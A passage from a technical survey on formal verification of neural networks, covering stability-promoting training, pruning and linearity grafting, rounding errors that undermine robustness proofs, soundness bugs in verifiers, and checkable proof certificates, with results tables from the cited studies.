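The product l·u is negative for an unstable neuron and positive for a stable one, so the penalty is close to 1 when the neuron is very unstable and close to −1 when it is very stable. Training computes l and u with interval arithmetic and uses gradient descent to push them to the same side of 0.

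The table shows the results on MNIST at a radius of 0.1 for a network with two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons. The verifier used the mixed-integer encoding, with a limit of 120 seconds per image.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Upper limit from verifier | Certified accuracy | Unstable neurons | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial* | 99.17% | 95.04% | 96.00% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
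| + ℓ1 regularization | 99.00% | 95.25% | 95.98% | 82.17% | 505 | 22.0 s |
| + weight pruning | 98.99% | 95.38% | 94.93% | 89.13% | 503 | 11.7 s |
| + ReLU pruning | 98.94% | 95.12% | 94.45% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.4 s |
| + RS loss | 98.68% | 95.13% | 94.38% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.5 s |

*Verified on 100 images only, with a limit of one hour each.

Certified accuracy rose from 19% to 94.33%, but both upper limits stayed between 94% and 96%, so the first network may have been just as robust as the last. Verification time certainly fell, from about 50 minutes per image to half a second. Weight pruning roughly halved the solving time while barely changing the number of unstable neurons, presumably because the solver handles sparser constraints faster. Sparsity can thus speed up verification even when it doesn't make neurons stable.

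The RS loss had a small effect on true robustness here, somewhere between a loss of 0.12 percentage points and a gain of 2.80. Between 91.58% and 94.45% of images were robust without it, and between 94.33% and 94.38% were robust with it.

On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the RS loss raised certified accuracy from 7.09% to 20.27%, but it lowered clean accuracy from 50.69% to 40.45% and accuracy under PGD from 31.28% to 26.78%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the additional proofs mainly to faster verification. The network trained with the RS loss was robust on at most 22.74% of images, so if the true robust accuracy of the network trained without it was even roughly the 31.28% measured under PGD, the RS loss made the network less robust.

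Accuracy under PGD can overstate robustness, however. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, it rose slightly with the RS loss, from 91.64% to 92.05%. But the verifier found enough counterexamples to show that the true robust accuracy of the network trained with the RS loss was at most 81.70%. Even with 40 steps per attack, PGD had missed adversarial examples for more than 10% of the images.

Across the three MNIST radii, the RS loss made verification 4 to 13 times faster and lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point. On CIFAR-10 the speedup was only 1.6 to 3.7 times. A heavier penalty on MNIST removed 84% of the unstable neurons and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered clean accuracy by a full point.

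The kind of pruning also affects how easy a network is to verify. Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, compared removing neurons with removing individual weights in fully connected networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Before pruning, complete verifiers mostly failed to finish within 10 minutes on a network with about 50,000 connections and 896 neurons (probably including the 784 input pixels). Removing neurons helped every verifier they tried, and with some settings a verifier could finish every query. Removing weights helped only on small networks and at high rates, such as 90%. This would make sense if case splits are the main obstacle, since a neuron that loses some of its weights may still switch between active and inactive.

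Li and colleagues adapted the RS loss to pruning. Many networks rescale the values in each channel by a learned factor γ, and a channel with a small γ has little influence. Their loss term, NRSLoss, penalizes unstable neurons more when their channel's γ is small, so it mainly stabilizes neurons that the network can do without. They combined it with iterative pruning, which trains a network, removes the smallest weights, resets the others to their initial values and trains again.

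Li and colleagues found that pruning raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 12.5% to 24.5% in adversarially trained networks. They also reported gains of 1.6% to 7.1% for existing pruning methods and 8.2% for NRSLoss. These gains came after certified training according to the paper's introduction, but after standard training according to its abstract. The researchers also found sparse networks, which they call certified lottery tickets, that matched the original in both clean and certified accuracy.

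Iterative pruning produces a newly trained network, so it could change true robustness. Li and colleagues believe it improves both robustness and the tightness of the bounds. But the largest gains came after adversarial training, which typically leaves many neurons unstable and proofs hard to find. This suggests much of the improvement comes from easier verification.

### Replacing switching neurons with straight lines

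In linearity grafting, Chen and colleagues replaced a neuron's ReLU with a line ax + b. Lahav and Katz also used lines, but they calculated each one from the neuron's bounds to limit the error. Chen and colleagues instead learned a and b by further training and didn't try to preserve the original function. Pruning a neuron is the special case in which a and b are both 0.

The method starts with an adversarially trained network and ranks its neurons twice, by how many images they are unstable on and by how strongly they influence the result. It then replaces the activation functions of neurons that are often unstable but have little influence with linear functions. Chen and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 32.3% for a network with at least 17 million parameters. Their introduction gives the perturbation radius as 8/255, but their main results table uses 2/255 for every dataset except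 MNIST. The smaller radius is more plausible, since Han and Kim's reproduction on a network of this size reached only 9.4% at 2/255.

Han and Kim instead select neurons with wide intervals and large outgoing weights, because these loosen the next layer's bounds the most. They also add a penalty on the slope s = u/(u − l) of the line that bounds an unstable ReLU from above, which should push s towards 0 or 1. The printed formula, 1 − tanh(2(1 − s)²), is highest at s = 1, so it doesn't have this effect. Replacing 1 − s with 1 − 2s would fix it, so the printed version may be a misprint.

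The table shows Han and Kim's results for both methods, each with a stability penalty, ℓ1 regularization and some weight pruning. Chen and colleagues' method uses the RS loss here. The attack was PGD with 100 steps and 100 restarts. The certified figures cover the first 1,000 test images.

| Images and network | Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Unstable neurons |
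|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255; 4 layers | adversarial training | 80.1% | 63.0% | 36.7% | 16.7% |
| | Chen and colleagues | 71.9% | 57.7% | 49.0% | 5.7% |
| | Han and Kim | 71.1% | 56.4% | 52.0% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255; 17 million parameters | adversarial training | 89.6% | 74.1% | 0.2% | 17.3% |
| | Chen and colleagues | 75.5% | 60.4% | 25.5% | 8.4% |
| | Han and Kim | 68.9% | 55.8% | 51.4% | 1.2% |
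| MNIST, 0.1; 7-layer convolutional | Chen and colleagues | 99.3% | 97.7% | 95.3% | 5.1% |
| | Han and Kim | 97.7% | 86.7% | 81.8% | 0.3% |

On the large CIFAR-10 network, Han and Kim's grafting method raised certified accuracy from 0.2% to 51.4%, while accuracy under attack fell by 18 points. The grafted network is robust on at most 55.8% of images. Grafting could have made the network more robust only if the attack missed adversarial examples for more than 18% of the images on the original network, which is unlikely given the attack's many steps and restarts. Grafting probably made the network less robust but let a verifier prove much more of the robustness that remained.

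On MNIST, Han and Kim's network has almost no unstable neurons, yet it withstood the attack on only 86.7% of images. The network with about 20 times as many unstable neurons is provably robust on 95.3%. The network that looks easier to verify is therefore certainly less robust, however good the attack was, so reducing the number of unstable neurons is not a defence in itself.

Certified training did better than grafting on the smaller CIFAR-10 network. In Han and Kim's comparison, MTL-IBP reached 71.5% clean accuracy, 62.0% accuracy under attack and 57.0% certified accuracy, all higher than their own grafting method with the slope penalty. The advantage of grafting was that it trained faster, taking 39 minutes without the slope penalty, compared with 183 for MTL-IBP.

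### A sparser network that became more robust

The clearest evidence of a real improvement comes from Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*. They start with a trained network and replace the weights of one layer at a time. For each layer, a linear program finds the weights and constants with the smallest total absolute value that satisfy three conditions on a set of validation images:

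- every neuron from that layer onwards keeps its state, active or inactive
- the layer's outputs stay within a chosen distance of their old values
- the network still picks the right class, optionally by a required margin

They then used Marabou, a complete verifier, to check a fully connected MNIST network with two layers of 50 neurons before and after this procedure. For each of 200 test images and each of the 9 wrong classes, Marabou had 10 minutes to determine whether an attacker could produce that class. The table counts the 1,800 cases:

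| Original network | New network: robust | New network: not robust | New network: timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Not robust | 269 | 275 | 261 |
| Timeout | 927 | 0 | 27 |

In 269 cases, Marabou found an adversarial example for the original network and proved that the new one had none. The opposite never happened. The new network is also robust in more cases overall, even if the original was robust in every case that timed out. The original would then be robust in 41 + 927 + 27 = 995 cases, while the new network is robust in at least 41 + 269 + 927 = 1,237.

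However, sparsity may not be the cause. The linear program also shrinks the remaining weights, which makes the network less sensitive to its input, and the required margin directly favours robustness. Baninajjar and colleagues also tested nine networks, each with seven layers of 200 neurons, that other researchers had pruned by removing the smallest 10% to 90% of the weights. These were no easier to verify than the unpruned network.

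The improvement on larger networks is harder to judge, because more than 75% of Marabou's queries timed out. For a network with eight layers of 200 neurons, the verifier ERAN, which uses approximate bounds, proved 22.5% of images robust at a radius of 0.01 before the procedure and 80% afterwards. But another approximate verifier, SafeDeep, had already proved 73% robust on the original network, so most of ERAN's gain came from the network becoming easier to verify.

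### How much pruning is too much

Le and Cao's experiment tests how the proportion of removed weights affects verification. They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST and ten on a NASA set of Mars photographs, in which the task is to detect frost. They then pruned each network at eight different rates, and retrained every version until it reached the same minimum accuracy, 99.4% for MNIST and 84% for frost. The table gives the average number of images, out of 100, that α,β-CROWN proved robust, with the standard deviation across the ten networks:

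| Convolutional weights removed | MNIST, 0.006 | MNIST, 0.007 | MNIST, 0.008 | Frost, 0.0003 | Frost, 0.0006 | Frost, 0.0009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.6 ± 22.3 | 54.3 ± 28.9 | 22.3 ± 20.5 | 77.3 ± 6.0 | 62.1 ± 5.9 | 39.1 ± 11.8 |
| 20% | 75.0 ± 19.5 | 41.6 ± 26.8 | 11.8 ± 13.1 | 77.6 ± 7.4 | 62.9 ± 7.0 | 36.5 ± 12.8 |
| 40% | 84.4 ± 13.5 | 59.7 ± 27.1 | 25.1 ± 24.8 | 79.8 ± 3.6 | 63.3 ± 5.3 | 35.6 ± 14.8 |
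| 60% | 75.5 ± 18.6 | 44.2 ± 27.2 | 15.5 ± 17.4 | 80.1 ± 4.7 | 64.2 ± 5.8 | 38.9 ± 13.0 |
| 70% | 65.9 ± 20.3 | 33.6 ± 26.7 | 10.8 ± 14.0 | 82.1 ± 2.1 | 65.3 ± 2.8 | 39.1 ± 8.5 |
| 80% | 51.2 ± 16.8 | 16.6 ± 14.3 | 2.1 ± 4.3 | 81.4 ± 4.2 | 63.8 ± 5.7 | 37.9 ± 9.7 |

Le and Cao conclude that light pruning is best for MNIST and heavy pruning for frost, but the MNIST networks vary too much to support the claim about light pruning. At a radius of 0.007, pruning 40% of the weights raised the average by 5.4 images. With ten networks per group and standard deviations near 28, the standard error of that difference is about 12.5, so chance could easily produce it. Pruning 20% lowered the average by 12.7 images, and there is no obvious reason why it should hurt if pruning 40% helps. Pruning 80% clearly hurt, lowering the average by 37.7 images, which is 3.7 times the standard error of that difference.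 Each pruned network comes from one of the ten unpruned ones, so comparing each with its original might reveal a smaller effect, but Le and Cao report only group averages.

The frost results vary less. At the smallest radius, pruning 70% raised the average by 4.8 images, or about 2.4 standard errors. That is the most favourable of 48 combinations of pruning rate and radius, which weakens what would otherwise be fairly strong evidence, and the gain disappears at 0.0009. The radii are also tiny. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.0003 is less than a tenth of one step in an ordinary image file. The more cautious conclusion is that the frost networks, unlike the MNIST networks, could lose 80% of their convolutional weights without becoming noticeably harder to verify.

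Le and Cao did not report any attacks, so their results can't distinguish robustness from ease of verification. The heavily pruned MNIST networks may have more adversarial examples, or their proofs may take longer than five minutes.

Pedley and colleagues attacked fully connected networks that control simulated robots and had been pruned during training. They averaged five training runs and compared the rewards under attack with those of an unpruned network. For a hopping robot, rewards under attack rose until about 40% of the weights were gone. For a two-legged walker, they rose at first but collapsed beyond 50%. At the best pruning rate for each robot and method, rewards under attack were 1.1 to 1.6 times those of the unpruned network. This suggests that moderate pruning during training can improve real robustness, although the gains were weaker and less consistent against an attack that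 targets the network's estimate of future rewards.

Research on pruning image classifiers usually aims only to lose as little robustness as possible. *Adversarial pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reviews 26 such methods. One of the best known, HYDRA, gives every weight an importance score and adjusts the scores to minimize the loss on adversarial examples. It then removes the weights with the lowest scores and continues adversarial training. HARP extends this by also learning how much to prune in each layer. According to Han and Kim, it can remove up to 99% of a network's parameters with minimal effect on accuracy under attack.

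Piras and colleagues expect robustness to be harder to preserve than ordinary accuracy during pruning. A robust classifier has to separate whole neighbourhoods of images rather than single images. This requires a more complex boundary between classes, and a pruned network has fewer parameters to form it.

Piras and colleagues also found that the evidence for many pruning methods was weak. Only 9 of the 26 had been tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that usually finds more adversarial examples than PGD alone, and three evaluations ran PGD for fewer than 10 steps. They therefore built a benchmark that uses AutoAttack to test pruned networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, at a radius of 8/255 and with up to 99% of the weights removed. Strong attacks are especially important at this radius because verifiers can prove little about adversarially trained networks.

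## What the proofs leave out in a deployed network

A verifier proves a statement about a mathematical function, but a deployed network is a program that computes this function only approximately. Even a correct proof may not apply to the program, because the program rounds numbers or receives an input outside the set that the proof covers. Verifiers also have bugs, so the proof itself may be wrong.

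### Rounding

Most verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and Marabou, reason about exact real numbers. Networks usually run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits and rounds after every operation. Because of this rounding, (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), and a property that holds for real numbers can fail. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) give the example of the activation function x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases in real arithmetic as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, it drops from 0.9375 to 0.93749994 when x rises from 15 to about 15.000003.

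Merging and folding neurons change the order of operations, so two networks that are equivalent in exact arithmetic can give slightly different outputs when they run. An example is the small network that LEO's operations reduced from four neurons to two, with the output 3b + d − 1. At x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.3, in 64-bit arithmetic, the original network adds 1.4 and 1.8 and outputs 3.2. The smaller network computes 3 × 1.4 as 4.199999999999999, then subtracts 1 and outputs 3.1999999999999993. Deleting a neuron that always outputs 0 is safer, because adding 0 doesn't change a sum, but a software library may add the remaining terms in a different order once the layer is smaller.

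Such small rounding differences change a classifier's answer only when two scores are almost tied. Deleting a neuron that is wrongly thought to be inactive can do more damage. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) describes a case in which rounding leads a verifier to conclude wrongly that a neuron never becomes active. An engineer can prevent this with a safety margin. If rounding can change a neuron's weighted sum by at most e, a proven upper limit on that sum below −e guarantees that the neuron also outputs 0 in the deployed network. If two networks agree within a tolerance τ in exact arithmetic, their computed outputs differ by at most τ plus the largest rounding error of each.

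Rounding can also invalidate robustness proofs. Jia and Rinard tested a complete verifier on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks they had trained to be robust. They adjusted the brightness of images until the verifier could only just prove them robust, then found adversarial examples within the supposedly safe radius. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues built networks whose true robustness was far from what a leading complete verifier computed. They could also add a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger) to any network without the verifier detecting it. A very small change to the weights defeats their attack, but they expect other attacks are possible. Other researchers have built networks whose hidden behaviour depends on the machine that runs them.

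These results matter most to someone who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted source. For networks trained in good faith, the danger seems much smaller. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested the certifier from *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), a program that is itself proven correct for real arithmetic. The certifier calculates a constant Lⱼ that limits how fast the correct class's lead over class j can shrink as the input changes. It then declares an input robust if

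lead over class j > Lⱼ·ε for every other class j

where ε limits the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On three ordinary networks, for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, an attack on every certified test image found none.

Murray then deliberately altered the weights. The MNIST network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were now false. The Fashion-MNIST network had at least 204 false certificates (2.5% of its total), and the CIFAR-10 network had at least 370 (7.9%). The certifier had no bug, but it did not account for rounding.

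Murray's remedy is to require a larger lead:

lead over class j > Lⱼ·ε + Eⱼ

Here Eⱼ is a proven limit on how much rounding can affect the lead, both at the input and anywhere within the radius. The new certifier rejected every false certificate in these experiments. The table compares its certified accuracy on fully connected networks in 32-bit arithmetic with that of ERAN, which can also account for rounding. EMNIST consists of handwritten characters.

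| Images | Murray, ignoring rounding | Murray, with rounding | ERAN, ignoring rounding | ERAN, with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |

The comparison favours Murray's certifier, because the networks were trained to suit this kind of check. But ERAN had to certify a smaller set of changes, and Murray's configuration of it underestimated the rounding. Neither tool lost anything in 64-bit arithmetic, but both failed to certify any results in 16-bit arithmetic.

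The 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 network but lost very little, so network size doesn't explain the large loss on CIFAR-10. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, and CIFAR-10 images are very large relative to the radius of 0.141.

Another approach is to verify the network's program code. Manino and colleagues wrote 912 test programs in C, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on them. On average, the verifiers gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time, so this approach isn't ready for whole networks. Jia and Rinard also suggest using quantized networks, which compute with integers, because integer sums are exact in any order unless they exceed the largest number the hardware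 can store.

### Verifiers with bugs

Researchers usually check verifiers against one another, since a counterexample from one tool exposes a false proof from another. This doesn't work on hard instances where nobody can find a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, for example, Marabou reported a proof for every instance in the vision transformer set. No other tool could refute any of these proofs, and the organizers only later found that the results were unsound.

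In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built a test with known answers by training networks to contain hidden counterexamples. They generated random inputs with 10 to 75 values each and, for each network, chose one point near each of 10 inputs to become a counterexample. They trained the network to misclassify these points, but only by a small margin, and to resist PGD attacks everywhere else. Each training step reused adversarial examples from up to 300 recent passes over the data to keep the network from losing its resistance to earlier attacks. They then discarded every counterexample that AutoAttack or a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts could find, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. The test also includes ordinary inputs so that developers can't assume the answer is always "not robust".

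Any proof for one of the 206 instances is false. Zhou and colleagues report percentages for each network, which correspond to these totals:

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting the input region | 7 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting the input region | 4 | average pooling |
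| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh, vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | none (transformers not supported) |
| PyRAT | 0 | none (transformers not supported) |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. An average-pooling layer replaces each small window of an image with its mean, and both tools relied on a library that assumed these windows never overlap or leave gaps. The library's developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases, and both tools adopted the fix. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an external solver.

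None of the tools gave a false proof for a fully connected ReLU network or for a convolutional ReLU network without pooling. This is reassuring because most of the evidence on simplification and hardening comes from such networks. But a verifier that often times out produces fewer proofs that could be false. PyRAT proved robustness for 25% of the ordinary inputs to the smallest convolutional networks, and α,β-CROWN for up to 45%. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) complements this test with instances known to be robust, so any counterexample a verifier reports for them must be wrong.

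A false proof is more harmful in simplification than in hardening. A false robustness proof makes the certified accuracy too high but doesn't change the network, whereas a false stability proof can lead an engineer to delete a neuron that the network needs. Comparing the original and simplified networks on many inputs may reveal the error, but not if the neuron is active only on rare inputs.

### Proofs that a small program can check

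Verifiers are large and change often, so verifying them directly is impractical. Instead, a verifier can record a proof of each result, which a much simpler program called a proof checker then checks. A counterexample needs no further proof, since anyone can run it through the network. Proving that no counterexample exists is harder, and *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced a method for producing such proofs that builds on the Marabou verifier.

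The proof is a tree that follows the verifier's case splits. The checker confirms that each split covers both states of a neuron, then checks that each final case is impossible. Suppose a network's output is y = q + 2r, where q and r are outputs of ReLU neurons, and the verifier has proved that y is always above −1. A counterexample would need

q + 2r − y = 0 with q ≥ 0, r ≥ 0 and y ≤ −1

But the left side is then at least 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, so it can't be 0. Larger cases involve many equations, and the proof contains a multiplier for each. The checker multiplies each equation by its number, adds the results and confirms that the total can't be 0 within the variables' limits. By the Farkas lemma, such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. Checking them takes only simple arithmetic and no search. If rounding caused an error in the verifier's result, the check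 fails and the user gets a warning.

The main drawback is the size of the proofs. The verifier records every limit it derives for a neuron during the search, even if the final contradictions don't depend on it. A method that always produced short proofs would settle a major open problem by showing that NP equals coNP, but many individual proofs can be shortened. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) trace which recorded limits each contradiction uses and delete the rest. They then check whether a contradiction would still hold with weaker limits. For example, suppose a total must be 0 but the recorded limits keep it at or below −2. If removing one limit raises that maximum to −1, the contradiction still holds, so that limit can be deleted too.

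The table compares proofs before and after the version of this procedure that considers the whole proof when choosing what to delete. Size is the average number of multiplier lists per proof.

| Networks | Activation neurons | Size before | Size after | Checking before | Checking after | Change in verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66.4 s | 8.2 s | +8% |
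| Control systems | 65–198 | 163,592 | 51,493 | 13.8 s | 2.8 s | +20% |
| MNIST | 1,750 | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633 s | 365 s | +10% |
| Wine types | 112 | 55,343 | 34,847 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s | −1% |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 | 8,027 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s | +7% |
| Sentences | 128 | 55,067 | 10,063 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s | +8% |

Smaller proofs also save memory. On ACAS Xu, 57 of 180 queries originally ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes. None did with the simplest version of the procedure, and the number of proven properties rose from 82 to 107. But the largest of these networks has only 1,750 neurons, far fewer than the networks that α,β-CROWN can handle without recording proofs. Proof checking may suit simplification, because an engineer deletes a neuron only once, so a slow check is acceptable.

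The checker needs to be correct too. Marabou's first checker was a C++ program that itself used floating-point numbers. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, a language in which programmers can also prove properties of their programs. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, and its core is proven correct, including its use of the Farkas lemma. It is slower, and Desmartin and colleagues left a proof of the whole program for later. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a format that would let various solvers export their reasoning as exact fractions, so users wouldn't have to trust the solver.

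*TorchLean* (2026) lets engineers define a neural network in Lean, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof). They write the definition in the style of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, and use it both to run the network and to prove properties of it. Lean checks certificates from outside verifiers against this definition before accepting them. However, the fast routines that do the heavy arithmetic are not verified, so a bug in them could make the running network differ from the verified one.

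Generative AI is making this kind of formalization easier. Murray developed the theory of rounding with Claude Code and ChatGPT and checked it with the Rocq proof assistant. Murray then only needed to confirm that the definitions, axioms and statements of the main theorems matched the intended mathematics. But the certifier that applies the theory is still an unverified Python program of about 2,000 lines.

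### Changes that a small radius does not cover

Even a correct proof covers only the inputs in its statement. Robustness proofs usually cover only tiny changes to each pixel's brightness, which excludes many ordinary changes to an image. Moving a white digit on a black background by one pixel is hardly visible to a person, but it changes some brightness values from 0 to about 1. Experiments on MNIST typically allow each value to change by at most 0.1 to 0.3.

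A proof about rotations or shifts needs an input set that contains those changes and leaves out most others. Increasing the radius of a per-pixel bound doesn't work, because if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 lets every image turn into the same uniform grey. No classifier can then be both correct and robust on images from two different classes.

Existing verifiers handle some of these sets well. If an attacker can change everything inside a 5 × 5 patch, each of its 25 pixels can take any value from 0 to 1 and the others stay constant. Such a patch has 24 × 24 = 576 possible positions in an MNIST image, so 576 ordinary queries cover them all. A uniform change in brightness is even simpler, because one number t describes it. An extra linear layer can add t to every pixel, so the verifier has to search only over t. Rotations also depend on one number, the angle, but pixel values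 don't change linearly with it. The verifier therefore has to divide the range of angles into small steps and bound every pixel within each step.

Some proofs cover more realistic changes, such as Sotoudeh and Thakur's guarantees for foggy digits. For text, Isac and colleagues' experiments include sentence networks with sets that represent changes to words or whole sentences. Of 1,080 queries on these networks, Marabou found counterexamples for 599 and proved up to 219. On robot-navigation properties, which concern obstacle avoidance rather than small perturbations, it found 2,126 counterexamples and 214 proofs. Verifiers can thus check more meaningful properties on small networks, but the networks often violate them.

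The choice of input set affects simplification less if the set includes every valid input. A rotated, foggy or partly covered digit still belongs to the full MNIST domain, so an exactly equivalent network gives the same answer as the original, apart from rounding. That answer may be wrong, but simplification didn't cause the error. The guarantee no longer applies if a later change in image scaling puts values outside the domain, as in the four-neuron example. A range check before the network can catch such inputs and send them to the original network.

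Networks simplified for a smaller region of inputs need more care. Each of Lahav and Katz's slices is valid only within its own box, and the circuits of Hadad and colleagues are proven only near a few sample images. A neuron that never fires in such a region may be essential on foggy images. Treating neurons as stable because they never changed state on the training images is riskier still, since those images don't cover new conditions.

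For hardening, certified accuracy is a statistic about the test set. If it is 64.4% on 10,000 images, it is probably within about one percentage point of that for new images from the same source, but it could be very different for another camera or season. Murray's certifier avoids part of this problem because it takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, so it can check each new input as it arrives. But a certified answer can still be wrong. On a particle-physics dataset, the exact-arithmetic version certified 82.88% of 500,000 test cases, but only 62.69% were both certified and correctly classified, so about one case in five was provably stable but wrong.

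A proof for a small radius still rules out every attack within that radius, including those nobody has invented yet. At a radius of 2/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to five different levels, so one proof can cover about 10²¹⁴⁷ altered images, far more than anyone could test. An attacker then has to make larger changes, which a person or a monitoring program is more likely to notice. The guarantee is therefore most useful where the attacker has to stay inconspicuous, such as when altering image files that people will also look at. It is much less useful for a street camera, because an attacker can put a sticker on a sign and nobody may check.
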